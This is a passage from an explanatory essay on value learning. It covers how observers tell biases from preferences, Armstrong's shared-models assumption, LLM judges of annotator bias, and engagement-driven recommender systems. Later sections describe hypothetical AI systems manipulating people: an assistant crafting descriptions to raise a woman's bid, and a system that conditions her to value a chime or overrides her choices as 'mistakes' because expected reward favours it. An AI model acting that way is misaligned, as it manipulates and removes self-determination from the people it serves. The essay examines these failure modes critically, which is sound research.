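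But if we judge explanations only by how rational they make the woman seem, we get the auction wrong. We would favour the explanation that she enjoys matching the number, because her £6 bid would then not be a mistake.

The friend probably rejects it because she also assumes that the woman's tastes are ordinary. In Baker and colleagues' formula, the prior represents this assumption. Suppose the friend thinks that one person in 1,000 enjoys matching numbers, and that 300 in 1,000 are swayed by numbers without wanting to be. Both explanations predict the £6 bid equally well, so the odds stay at 300 to 1 in favour of a bias.

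The same reasoning may explain the verdicts people are expected to give in Armstrong's other chocolate cases. Nearly everyone likes delicious chocolate, and it is hard to think of anyone who is swayed by its flavour against her will, so the observer infers a preference. With the rude vendor, one observer might think that 400 people in 1,000 object to rewarding bad manners and 300 are merely flustered, which makes a preference slightly more likely. Another might estimate 200 and 400 and reach the opposite verdict. Nobody has tested this extension, and the mazes contained no biases of this kind. If it is right, the verdict on the auction comes entirely from what observers already believe about people.

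### Plans that fail

Baker and colleagues' model allows only random mistakes. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) adds mistakes that come from bad planning. Its observer assumes that a person plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out those steps, and then plans again.

The study used a game in which a player moves through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. A short-sighted player may use her key on the first door between her and the gem she wants, then get stuck at a second. In a small pilot, eight people judged the player's goal on ten routes, six of which included poor or failed plans. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the new model's and 0.51 with those of a noisy-rationality model.

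*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) explains where noisy rationality goes wrong. On one route, the player opens the first door to the red gem, which permanently locks her out of it. People conclude at that moment that she wants the red gem, although they know she can't reach it. The noisily rational model instead gives more probability to the yellow gem, the only one she can still reach without a key.

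Their own model also allows for slips, such as dropping something in the wrong place, and for confusion about the goal. In a second game, the player stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When she spells "paer", people infer that she wants "pear". The noisily rational model gives more weight to "reap", because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

After exclusions, 18 people judged routes in the gem game and 27 judged sequences in the spelling game, with 16 examples in each game. The full model correlated best overall with their average judgements, at 0.87 for the gem game and 0.86 for the spelling game. However, simpler models did slightly better on slips, and noisy rationality also did well on the planning mistakes in the spelling game, perhaps because the player could undo them in a move or two.

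Alanqary and colleagues also asked participants whether each of the last two examples they saw contained a mistake. When there was no mistake, everyone answered correctly. When there was one, 81 per cent noticed it in the gem game and 70 per cent in the spelling game, and participants accurately identified slips only 20 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that people don't need to notice a mistake consciously to infer the goal behind it. So an observer could correctly infer what someone wanted without being able to describe their mistake accurately.

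### Not noticing the way through

People also make mistakes because they misunderstand their surroundings. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2023) gives the example of someone who stands in a bicycle lane without realising what it is. An observer who assumes the person knows it is a bicycle lane might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

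Their observer therefore infers two things at once, the person's reward function R and her simplified view of the task, T̃, from her route ζ:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

Suppose that anyone crossing the courtyard, whatever her goal, has a 20 per cent chance of not noticing the gap, and always walks round the wall if she misses it. The probability of walking round becomes 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 = 0.90 for someone who wants salad, and 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 = 0.30 for someone who wants a doughnut. An observer who started with even odds is now only 75 per cent sure that the woman wants salad, instead of 88 per cent. Allowing for oversights makes a confident error less likely, but it also makes the route less informative. If the observer thought that nobody ever noticed the gap, the route would be no evidence of what the woman wanted.

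Rane and colleagues tested people on mazes built from dark blue blocks. Some blocks had light blue notches that a person could walk through if she noticed them. In the difficult scenario, a person who prefers the pink goal overlooks the notches. She reaches the pink goal in the one maze where she can get to it without them, and settles for yellow in the other two. A system that inferred only her rewards assigned a high probability to her preferring yellow.

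The researchers showed 100 people four such scenarios, each with routes through three mazes, and asked whether the person realised she could use the notches and whether she preferred pink. In the difficult scenario, 70 per cent correctly inferred her preferred goal, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. People's answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the model that inferred both things and at 0.76 with the rewards-only model, though these correlations seem to rest on only four averages.

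The instructions told participants that people might overlook the notches, and that everyone would pick their preferred goal if they thought it was accessible. This almost gave participants the planner. The experiment shows that most people can reason from such assumptions, but it is weaker evidence that they would make them unprompted.

### Where observers agree

Most of the correlations in these experiments compare a model with average judgements, which it can match closely even when individuals disagree. Rane and colleagues' percentages measure agreement better. In the difficult scenario, where a mistake hid the preference, two participants picked at random would give the same answer about the preference roughly 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with at least 96 per cent in each of the other three. Evans and colleagues' participants also divided almost evenly over whether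 the walker who twice ended up in a doughnut shop preferred the café.

Culture is another source of disagreement. Macmillan's textbook section *Culture* describes a 1984 study in which the psychologist Joan Miller asked participants to explain everyday actions. According to Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, people in the United States cited personality or attitude in a greater share of their explanations than Hindus in India did. The difference was larger among adults than among children.

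*Culture and Cause* describes a similar contrast between American and Chinese students, who attributed social events, but not physical ones, to different causes. In explaining the same crimes, English-language newspapers placed more emphasis on the criminal's character, while Chinese-language newspapers placed more on his circumstances. In *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior*, Lillard reviews such variation and asks whether parts of the European-American understanding of the mind are universal.

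The distinction between character and circumstances in these studies is different from the one between preferences and biases. If a man misses a deadline, an observer who blames his character might mean that he doesn't care about the work, which is a claim about his reward function, or that he is bad at planning, which is a claim about his planner. An observer who learns that the man's mother was ill may see no mistake. So people who disagree about character and circumstances could easily disagree about irrationality too, but the studies don't measure how often they do.

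Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues report in *Bias Blind Spot* (2015) that people are also less likely to detect bias in themselves than in others. They developed a scale to measure this tendency and report that it measures something distinct from intelligence and decision-making ability. Of 661 people surveyed, only one claimed to be more biased than the average person, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Almost Everyone Believes They Are Less Biased Than Their Peers* (2015).

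People can have the blind spot and still agree about what a bias is. The woman and her friend may both think that a random number shouldn't affect a bid, while the woman denies that it affected hers. The friend is probably the better judge of whether it did. But when they agree that something affected the bid, the friend is no better than the woman at judging whether that effect is a bias.

No study seems to have directly measured how much people agree on whether an act shows a bias or a preference. Armstrong's verdicts on the three chocolate cases are predictions, and participants in the maze experiments judged goals, beliefs and mistakes in situations where the experimenter had set the correct answer. Researchers could test agreement directly and cheaply by describing the random number, the rude vendor and the delicious batch to people in several countries and counting how often pairs of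 them reach the same verdict.

### Shared minds or shared upbringing

Armstrong expects people to agree a good deal when they judge one another. His examples are that someone who turns red, shouts and punches you is probably angry with you, that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans, and that someone who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. He attributes this agreement to natural selection, which tends to reuse existing mechanisms. Different people therefore use the same kind of mental machinery to assess one another, and each person tends to assess others with the machinery she uses to assess herself. He accepts that these judgments still vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person.

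One view, which psychologists call *simulation*, is that people understand others by using their own minds as a model. The rival view is that people have a theory of how others behave. Baker and colleagues find that their results fit either view, although Saxe has argued against simulation elsewhere. They suggest measuring how observers plan their own routes, then checking whether running those plans in reverse predicts how the same observers interpret other people's routes.

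Whether people judge others by simulating them or by applying a theory matters when anchoring affects a choice. Suppose anchoring leads a woman to bid £6 at an auction for chocolate she values at £5. A friend who simulates the auction, and is as easily anchored, might also imagine bidding £6 for chocolate she valued at £5. She would then correctly infer that the woman values it at £5, without thinking about bias. A friend who relied on a theory that left out anchoring would infer £6.

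Shared culture could also produce the agreement Armstrong describes. Two people who grew up with the same stories about drunkenness will agree about drunks, whatever their innate psychology. Miller's results support this explanation for part of people's judgement, because the difference Miller found is larger in adults than in children, which suggests it is learned.

Evidence from infants supports another part of Armstrong's argument. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which babies aged six to twelve months expected even simple moving shapes to take efficient routes to their goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment in which 18-month-olds helped adults whose plans had failed. Children that young have had little time to learn their culture's opinions about reasonable behaviour.

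Most likely, people everywhere look for a goal that would make sense of an action, and learn from those around them which goals and excuses are plausible. They would then widely agree about someone who is stuck at a locked door, but agree less about someone who pays a rude vendor $5 less. Even if people agree because their minds work the same way, they could be wrong, just as almost everyone mistakenly sees the moon as larger near the horizon.

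## Giving a value-learning system people's judgements about irrationality

People sometimes misjudge one another, but their judgements could still help a system that has no other way to tell a bias from a preference. Armstrong proposes treating these judgements as evidence. His *shared-models assumption* is that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about what that person's preferences and rationality actually are. He labels the assumption β, but it is unrelated to the rationality parameter.

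### The customer and her reversed twin

In Armstrong's film example, the first agent values nuts and is swayed by the wheel by mistake, while the reverse is true of the second. A system using the passed-variables assumption can tell them apart only if it can read the messages inside each agent, and it accepts the second agent's odd preferences as readily as the first's.

Now suppose the system can't look inside the customer and knows only that she is human. It describes her offers to a passer-by, who thinks that she likes nuts and that the wheel misled her. Under the shared-models assumption, this is evidence that she resembles the first agent. But the assumption covers only humans. If somebody had built the second agent as a machine, the passer-by would be wrong about it.

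How much the system learns from people's verdicts depends on what it assumes about their errors. Suppose it starts with even odds between the two accounts and assumes that passers-by are right about such cases 80 per cent of the time. One verdict moves the odds to 4 to 1. If nine out of ten passers-by agree, and their errors are independent, the odds become 4⁸, or about 65,000 to 1. If they all grew up with the same ideas and make the same mistakes, ten verdicts provide little more evidence than one. The system can't learn the 80 per cent figure by watching people, because it would first have to know which customers were biased. Somebody has to supply the figure, which makes it a normative assumption like the others.

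### An assumption already in use

Armstrong warns that researchers often rely on this assumption without stating it. They choose the scenarios and adjust the formal model until the agent looks human. For example, they may assume that an agent is almost rational when it has only a few possible actions, but not when it has many. He sees nothing wrong with this as long as they make clear that they are projecting their own view of human rationality onto the agent, which is different from tuning the settings of an image-recognition program.

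A team modelling a woman's lunches has no list of her true preferences to test its model against, whereas a team working on image recognition can test its program on pictures that somebody has already labelled. Evans and colleagues' estimate of a 59 per cent probability that the walker prefers the café depends partly on the prior probability of very noisy behaviour. An engineer who thought that the walker had obviously given in to temptation might lower that prior until the estimate reached 80 per cent, and believe that the model had improved. The engineer's own verdict would then have entered the model through a noise setting, where nobody else would think to question it. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by surveying people and publishing how their answers compared with the model's.

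### A few labels and a library

The most direct way to supply judgements openly is to label some cases. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) suggests labels such as "the anchoring in this scenario is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". Programmers might also supply labels unintentionally whenever they correct an obvious mistake by the system.

A few labels contain far less information than a complete division of someone's behaviour into preferences, beliefs and biases. Armstrong hopes they can give the system a rough idea of what a preference is, which it could then use to learn the rest from psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels. These are full of human judgements about what people wanted and how they fooled themselves.

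Research on bias is not much use to a value-learning system unless the system is told to treat people's judgements about irrationality as evidence of what is irrational. Writing a paper is behaviour, like anything else people say or do, so without that instruction the system could read a paper on anchoring and learn only what the psychologist was likely to write.

Even a plain statement of preference needs interpreting. Armstrong gives the example of a quotation attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Before putting this ranking into a reward function, a sensible reader would ask whether the quotation was genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how war has changed since. To answer, she would use her understanding of what people want and how they exaggerate, which is what the system was meant to learn from the text.

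Whether a few labels are enough depends partly on how the human mind works. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, biases have enough in common for the system to generalise from a few examples. In his pessimistic one, anchoring resembles a taste more than it resembles racial prejudice or hindsight bias. Moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust, and other preferences may similarly share machinery with biases. A system given labels for prejudice and hindsight bias might then classify anchoring as a taste. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier trained on wrongly labelled pictures.

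A system might instead try to copy people's ability to interpret one another, which Armstrong calls the "Human Agency Interpreter". If that ability is a fairly separate part of the mind, a few examples and a reference to the Wikipedia page on theory of mind might be enough to identify it. If it is closely intertwined with the rest of the mind, the system would already need a human theory of mind to identify it.

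The wording of the question also affects the labels. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments* describes a study in which some people assessed facts and others judged whether something broke a norm. The two groups' answers differed greatly, even when the first group knew what the facts were for. The researchers conclude that AI systems trained on the factual answers will apply norms more harshly than people do. Something similar could happen with biases. A system trained on answers to "Did the number change her bid?" might find many more biases than one trained on answers to "Was her bid a mistake?"

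A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests reducing the number of labels by comparing what people do with what they approve of. Suppose the woman in the canteen takes the doughnut nine days in ten, but approves when an assistant proposes salad. If her preferences are the same in both cases, the difference must come from a bias that affects one more than the other. The comparison doesn't show which one the bias affects more, since she might approve of salad only because it is respectable. It also misses any bias that affects both equally, as anchoring might. The commenter accepts that the system would still need some labels.

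### What language models take from psychology papers

Language models have already been trained on much of what people have written about irrationality. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, handle reports of human choices. Both models now have much stronger successors.

In one experiment, the models read that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value, and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Someone who valued the currencies equally would make the same choices, because each gives them more units. The first choice shows only that people value a Tana at less than 12/11 of a Tenit. But GPT-4o always concluded that people preferred Tenits. Both models then favoured Tenits in their own choices, about as strongly as when they had read that people would give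 up money to get them.

Another experiment tested *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. The models read the abstract of one of three meta-analyses, then accepted or rejected a series of coin tosses. With nothing to read, GPT-4o gave losses about 1.09 times the weight of gains. This figure rose to 1.79 after it read an abstract that reported a human figure of 1.96, and was 1.04 after one that reported 1.07. When it read the full papers instead, the figures were 1.52 and 1.08. The paper that reported the largest bias also described it as a bias, but GPT-4o still copied it. The effect on Qwen was in the same direction but much smaller.

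This experiment is only indirect evidence about value learning. The instructions told the models to answer using only the text provided, which may explain some of the copying. Yechiam and Tarabeih also asked the models how they would choose, not whether a loss-averse person was making a mistake. The currency experiment is more worrying because GPT-4o drew a false conclusion about what people want.

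The three meta-analyses also show a problem with telling a system to trust psychology papers. They estimate the weight on losses at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07, and Yechiam co-wrote the one with the lowest figure. Suppose a man turns down a coin toss that would win him $6 or lose him $4. At 1.96, the loss feels like $7.84, so loss aversion explains his refusal. At 1.07, it feels like only $4.28, and the system needs another explanation, such as a dislike of gambling. Whether an assistant overrides his refusal could therefore depend on which paper it has read.

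### A language model as the judge

Horter and colleagues directly ask a language model to estimate the probability, D, that a choice reflects a bias. They set the rationality parameter to logistic(k × (θ − D)), so a choice gets less weight the higher D is.

This can reverse a majority. For example, three of the four annotators chose the feminist bank teller, which gave that response a lead of 1.1 points. If their choices get a rationality parameter of 0.02 and the fourth annotator's choice gets 0.98, the best fit puts the correct response about 3.5 points ahead.

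The researchers tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 covering 29 biases, after the team removed questions about stereotyping. They reduced each question to two responses, one correct and one biased. The team used simulated annotators instead of humans, and set them to prefer the biased response three times as often as the correct one.

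On the BRU questions, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking correctly identified the more biased response in 98.0 per cent of pairs. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, judged CogBias and tended to pick the wrong response on some biases. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where this happened and reverse the model's scores on those biases. After this calibration, it was correct on 82.2 per cent of pairs. This is some support for Armstrong's optimistic scenario, since a few labels made the judge's knowledge usable. Without the labels, training would have given the most weight to the wrong choices on those biases.

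For CogBias, k was 30 and θ was 0.40, which makes the formula almost an on-off switch. A D of 0.3 gives a rationality parameter of about 0.95, and a D of 0.5 gives about 0.05. For BRU, k was 100 and θ was the median of the judge's scores.

The table shows how often the trained language model answered correctly on CogBias. Before this training, it did so 42.4 per cent of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Rationality parameter fixed at 1 | Adjusted by the judge |
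|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Random number | 49.3% | 83.7% |

When there were three biased labels for each correct one, other fixed values did no better. A second language model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8 to 60.0 per cent with the adjusted method. Training on CogBias barely changed performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

The BRU results are weaker. The adjusted method scored 49.2 per cent, compared with 9 to 10 per cent for the fixed values. But the test had only 21 questions, and the 8.3-point improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant. Guessing at random between two answers would score 50 per cent. The method therefore stopped the bad labels from making the model much worse, but there is little evidence that the model learned to avoid the biases.

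The benefit depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. On the 21 CogBias biases where the judge was more than 85 per cent accurate, the adjusted method beat the fixed one by more than 80 points. On the four where it was less than 55 per cent accurate, the gain was at most 1 point. The judge also had to consider the annotator's answer. When the researchers adjusted the parameter based only on how likely the question was to produce a bias, the BRU score fell to 9.4 per cent, because the method then discounted annotators who had avoided the bias along with those who had shown it.

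### When there is no correct answer

Every question in these experiments had a correct answer, so nobody had to decide whether a choice reflected a bias or a preference. That decision is much harder in Armstrong's case of the rude vendor. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to buy chocolates from a vendor who insulted him but charges $5 less. Three annotators in four prefer the response that advises him to go elsewhere. If the judge regards resentment of rudeness as a bias, it might give their choices 0.02 and the fourth annotator's 0.98. The reward model would then favour buying from the rude vendor by about 3.5 points. The arithmetic is the same as in the Linda problem, but here the overruled majority may have had a good reason for their choice.

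Giving a choice less weight also doesn't reveal what the annotator would have chosen without the bias. In the main experiment, every question had one correct label for every three biased ones, so useful information remained after the judge discounted the biased labels. If all four annotators had made the same mistake, discounting their choices would have left the system with almost no information about that question. Similarly, a system can ignore a woman's £6 bid for milk chocolate because she had just heard a high number, but ignoring the bid doesn't reveal that the chocolate is worth £5 to her.

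Real annotators would be harder to correct than simulated ones, because their mistakes would vary from question to question and the same person's choices might mix a bias with a strong opinion. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model reinterpret what people explicitly chose. They respond that they do so only where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally. This is true of their datasets, but the formula would work equally well on any other choice that the model rated unfavourably.

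### Whether language models judge people as people do

A language model can stand in for people's judgements only if it reaches similar verdicts. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models that are now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

The researchers first asked the models to predict human choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with a rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payout. People's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for humans had been.

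The second test used 47 choices between groups of sweets. The task was to rank the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet over two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, which fell to 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets.

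These results are consistent because people also overestimate how rational others are. In the original experiment with sweets, people's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumed the chooser was noisily rational. So GPT-4o interpreted choices much as people do, which is encouraging for the shared-models assumption. But it apparently also overestimated human rationality, and the second test contained no biases for it to detect.

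That overestimate could lead a system to mistake errors for preferences. When a woman pays £2 for a lottery ticket worth £1 on average, an observer who expects her to calculate correctly will suppose that she enjoys the draw, while one who knows how badly people judge small chances will give more weight to the possibility that she made a mistake. Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models to match people's expectations and people's behaviour. A value-learning system would probably need both, since it has to predict what the woman will do and know which part of her behaviour people would call an error.

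Some newer models make the same overestimate. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports on a game in which players pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is a half and the others average 40, the winning number is 20. A player who expects perfect logic from everyone picks 0 and loses. The models often lost by playing "too smart", whether their opponents were students or experienced scientists. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

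Other recent work studies models' own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models obey the axioms of rational choice more often when they reason before answering. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had models and people work out which of four buttons was most likely to show red. With extended reasoning, several models matched or beat people at drawing the right conclusion from the evidence, but none beat people at deciding which button to test. Neither study shows how these models judge people's mistakes. Researchers surveying people's verdicts on Armstrong's three chocolate cases could also ask current models the same questions.

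### Whose judgements to use

Even a perfect copy of people's judgements would include their disagreements. Suppose 55 people in 100 think that a customer who pays a rude vendor less is acting on principle, and 45 think that she is just flustered. A system that applied the majority verdict to every such customer would be wrong about those who were flustered. It could instead ask the customer herself, or ask her friends or people with a similar upbringing, who probably have a better model of her. The shared-models assumption doesn't determine how much each of these opinions should count, so the engineers would have to decide.

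The majority can also be wrong about what is rational. In the Linda problem, most people choose the feminist bank teller, so most would probably see nothing wrong with a friend who did the same. A system that took a vote would learn that the answer was fine. The judge in Horter and colleagues' experiment had to side with specialists against the public, which is easy to defend in this case because anyone can check the proof. Specialists deserve less deference when there is no proof, and they have sometimes mistaken a preference for a defect. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and a system that had learned from the psychiatry of the 1960s would have done the same.

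Another objection is that a system shouldn't have a catalogue of human errors. *The dangers in algorithms* (2022) concludes that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, however powerful the AI is, and recommends teaching it values directly. An assistant that knows that seeing a high number adds £1 to a woman's bid can show her one to make her bid more. But it is hard to tell a system that anchoring is a bias without telling it that people anchor. Language models probably have this information already, because they learn from text that describes these biases at length.

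Finally, people have no settled judgements about situations that nobody has been in. They have often dealt with sellers who start with a high price, but never with an assistant that writes 10,000 descriptions of a chocolate bar and shows a woman the one that will raise her bid the most. If she would normally pay £3 and now offers £9, some observers might say that the assistant had manipulated her, and others that it had taught her to appreciate good chocolate. Armstrong expects that, in the pessimistic scenario, a system will make large errors whenever it goes beyond its labelled cases, and that adding more labels may only slightly widen the range of cases it gets right. A system that looks for the acts with the highest inferred reward is especially likely to go beyond those cases, because a mistake about what counts as a preference can be enough to give an act a high score.

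## What it costs to draw the line in the wrong place

The woman who buys a weekly lottery ticket pays £2 for an average return of £1. If she buys it only because she overestimates small chances, she loses £1 a week. If she judges the chance correctly and gets £1.50 worth of pleasure from looking forward to the draw, she gains 50p a week. An assistant that mistakes the bias for a preference and keeps buying the tickets therefore costs her £1 a week, while one that mistakes the preference for a bias and cancels them costs her 50p. On these figures, an assistant should cancel the tickets unless it is at least two-thirds sure that she enjoys looking forward to the draw.

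Both errors are worse than the weekly sums suggest. If an assistant treats her purchases as preferences, it will look for other products that appeal to the same misjudgement, and sellers will readily supply them. If it treats her purchases as mistakes, it takes a decision away from her, which may matter to her more than 50p.

### Longer visits that are worth less

Online platforms can easily make the first error, because they choose what to show people according to what keeps them watching. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. In their model, the platform's only goal is its users' welfare, so any harm comes from misunderstanding users and not from pursuing profit.

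Each user has two parts. System 1 acts on impulse, while System 2 thinks ahead, and the researchers treat System 2's preferences as the user's own. She views one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to System 1 and she goes straight on to the next. Otherwise System 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Each item also takes time she could have spent on something else worth W to her.

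Her visit therefore has two phases. In the first, she views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. In the second, System 2 has had enough but System 1 keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs her W. The totals are

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

System 2 foresees all this, and she doesn't visit at all if the expected benefit is negative. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9:

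| Chance that an item appeals to System 1 (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.91 (10/11) | 20 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. They prove that if the platform can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest visits gives the user no benefit. The platform would see her visits grow steadily from 10 items to 20, and then she would abruptly quit.

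The platform could not tell from session lengths alone that her benefit had fallen. If it kept p at 0 and raised q from 0.9 to about 0.93 by finding content that System 2 stays interested in for longer, her visits would also grow from 10 items to 14. But her benefit would rise from 10 to 14 instead of falling to 6.

Removing everything that appeals to impulse would be a mistake too, because content that makes people want more may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v is 2 + 0.4p. Then the best setting for her is p = 0.5, which gives her a benefit of 11, compared with 10 when p is 0. The longest visits, of about 24 items, again give her no benefit.

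In planner-reward terms, System 2's values are the reward function and System 1 is part of the planner. This is a normative assumption, which Kleinberg and colleagues state openly. Someone else could treat the impulses as the user's real tastes and System 2 as an obstacle to satisfying them.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) compared what Twitter showed people with what those people said they wanted. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting reactions such as retweeting, replying or lingering for two minutes.

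Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations.

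| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. For political tweets, engagement therefore conflicted with stated preferences. Across all topics, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement was a poor but not consistently misleading guide to what they said they wanted.

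Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets, about 20 in all, by whether the person had said yes, no or indifferent. The resulting top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because they included fewer attacks on the reader's own side and fewer tweets by the other side. They still contained about as much hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Some people apparently want to read attacks on their opponents even when they stop to think about it, which makes it harder to dismiss the taste as a reflex that the algorithm exploits.

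This re-ranking was exploratory, and the algorithm had picked about half the tweets available for re-ranking. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and some may have given the answer that sounded respectable.

A more recent experiment compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very heavily (Northwestern University, 2026). The team analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content while preserving people's enjoyment of the platform. This is some evidence that people value such posts less than their engagement suggests, although the designers had to decide which posts counted as toxic.

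### Taking over from the person

A system that treats someone's choices as mistakes has a reason to change them. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use planners and reward functions to describe how this could go wrong. Their system can either leave a person alone or make her behave from then on as if she were maximising a different reward function, which the system chooses. Manipulative advertising is a mild form of the second option, while drug injections and coercive brain surgery would be extreme forms.

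Suppose the system conditions a woman to spend her days listening to a chime. Three explanations fit everything she does, before and after:

- She is rational throughout, and her reward function values the chime once she has been conditioned.
- The conditioning destroyed her rationality but happened to make her do what she now values.
- She values the same things as before, and the conditioning stops her from pursuing them.

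Most people would choose the last explanation. A system that chose the first would count the conditioning as a success, much as an advertiser might conclude that customers really like a product because it sells, even though the advertising was manipulative.

Armstrong and Mindermann define an action as overriding a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her own policy leads to high regret, meaning that she gets much less than she could have, as measured by that function. A system can use this definition to distinguish an informative advertisement from a manipulative one, provided that it already has the right reward function.

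A system that is only nearly sure of the reward function may still choose to override it. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that the woman doesn't care about chimes and gives a probability of 0.01 to the reward function that values them after conditioning. Both reward functions agree about her ordinary life, which is worth 10. After conditioning, her life is worth 9 by the likely reward function and 200 by the improbable one. The expected value of conditioning her is

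0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91,

which is more than 10, so a system that maximises expected reward will condition her.

The figure of 200 is the most anyone could get over 200 steps, because rewards in this framework run from −1 to 1 at each step. Ordinary human wants are hard to satisfy and may yield a total of only 10, but a chime can sound at every step and earn the full 200. The system also picks which reward function to instil, so it can search for one that is very easy to satisfy and that it can instil with little loss under the likely reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous payoff makes up for a tiny probability.

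The result depends on how the engineers scale the reward functions. If they rescaled each one so that the best attainable total was 1, leaving her alone would score 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.9905, and conditioning her would score 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.901. The engineers can't tell from her behaviour which scale is right. This uncertainty is harmless when a system considers one reward function at a time, but it matters a great deal when the system averages over several.

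If the woman makes mistakes, the system can justify taking over without assuming an improbable reward. Suppose her day is worth 8 points when she plans it herself and would be worth 10 if she planned perfectly, so making her a perfect planner gains 2 points. But the system may be wrongly counting her long walk home as a planning error, when she values going through the park at 3 points. Her own plan is then worth 11 points, and the system's correction lowers that to 10 while appearing to help.

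The definition of overriding gives little protection here. Armstrong and Mindermann note that it has no natural default, so failing to make an imperfect person perfectly rational also counts as overriding her reward function. They admit that their formalism doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". Engineers could add a reward for her making her own decisions, but they would have to decide how large to make it. If it were too small, the system would still have an incentive to override her reward function.

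### When the planner is slightly wrong

No model of how a person decides will ever be perfect. Researchers use the term *misspecification* for a mismatch between the planner a system assumes and the person's actual planner. The practical question is how much misspecification a system can tolerate.

Some mismatches do little harm. For example, a system that sets the rationality parameter too high or too low still gets the order of the rewards right. But a system that ignores discounting can get the order wrong, and would infer that the woman who gave in at the doughnut shop's door valued the doughnut more than the café. Skalse and Abate study such mismatches more generally in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

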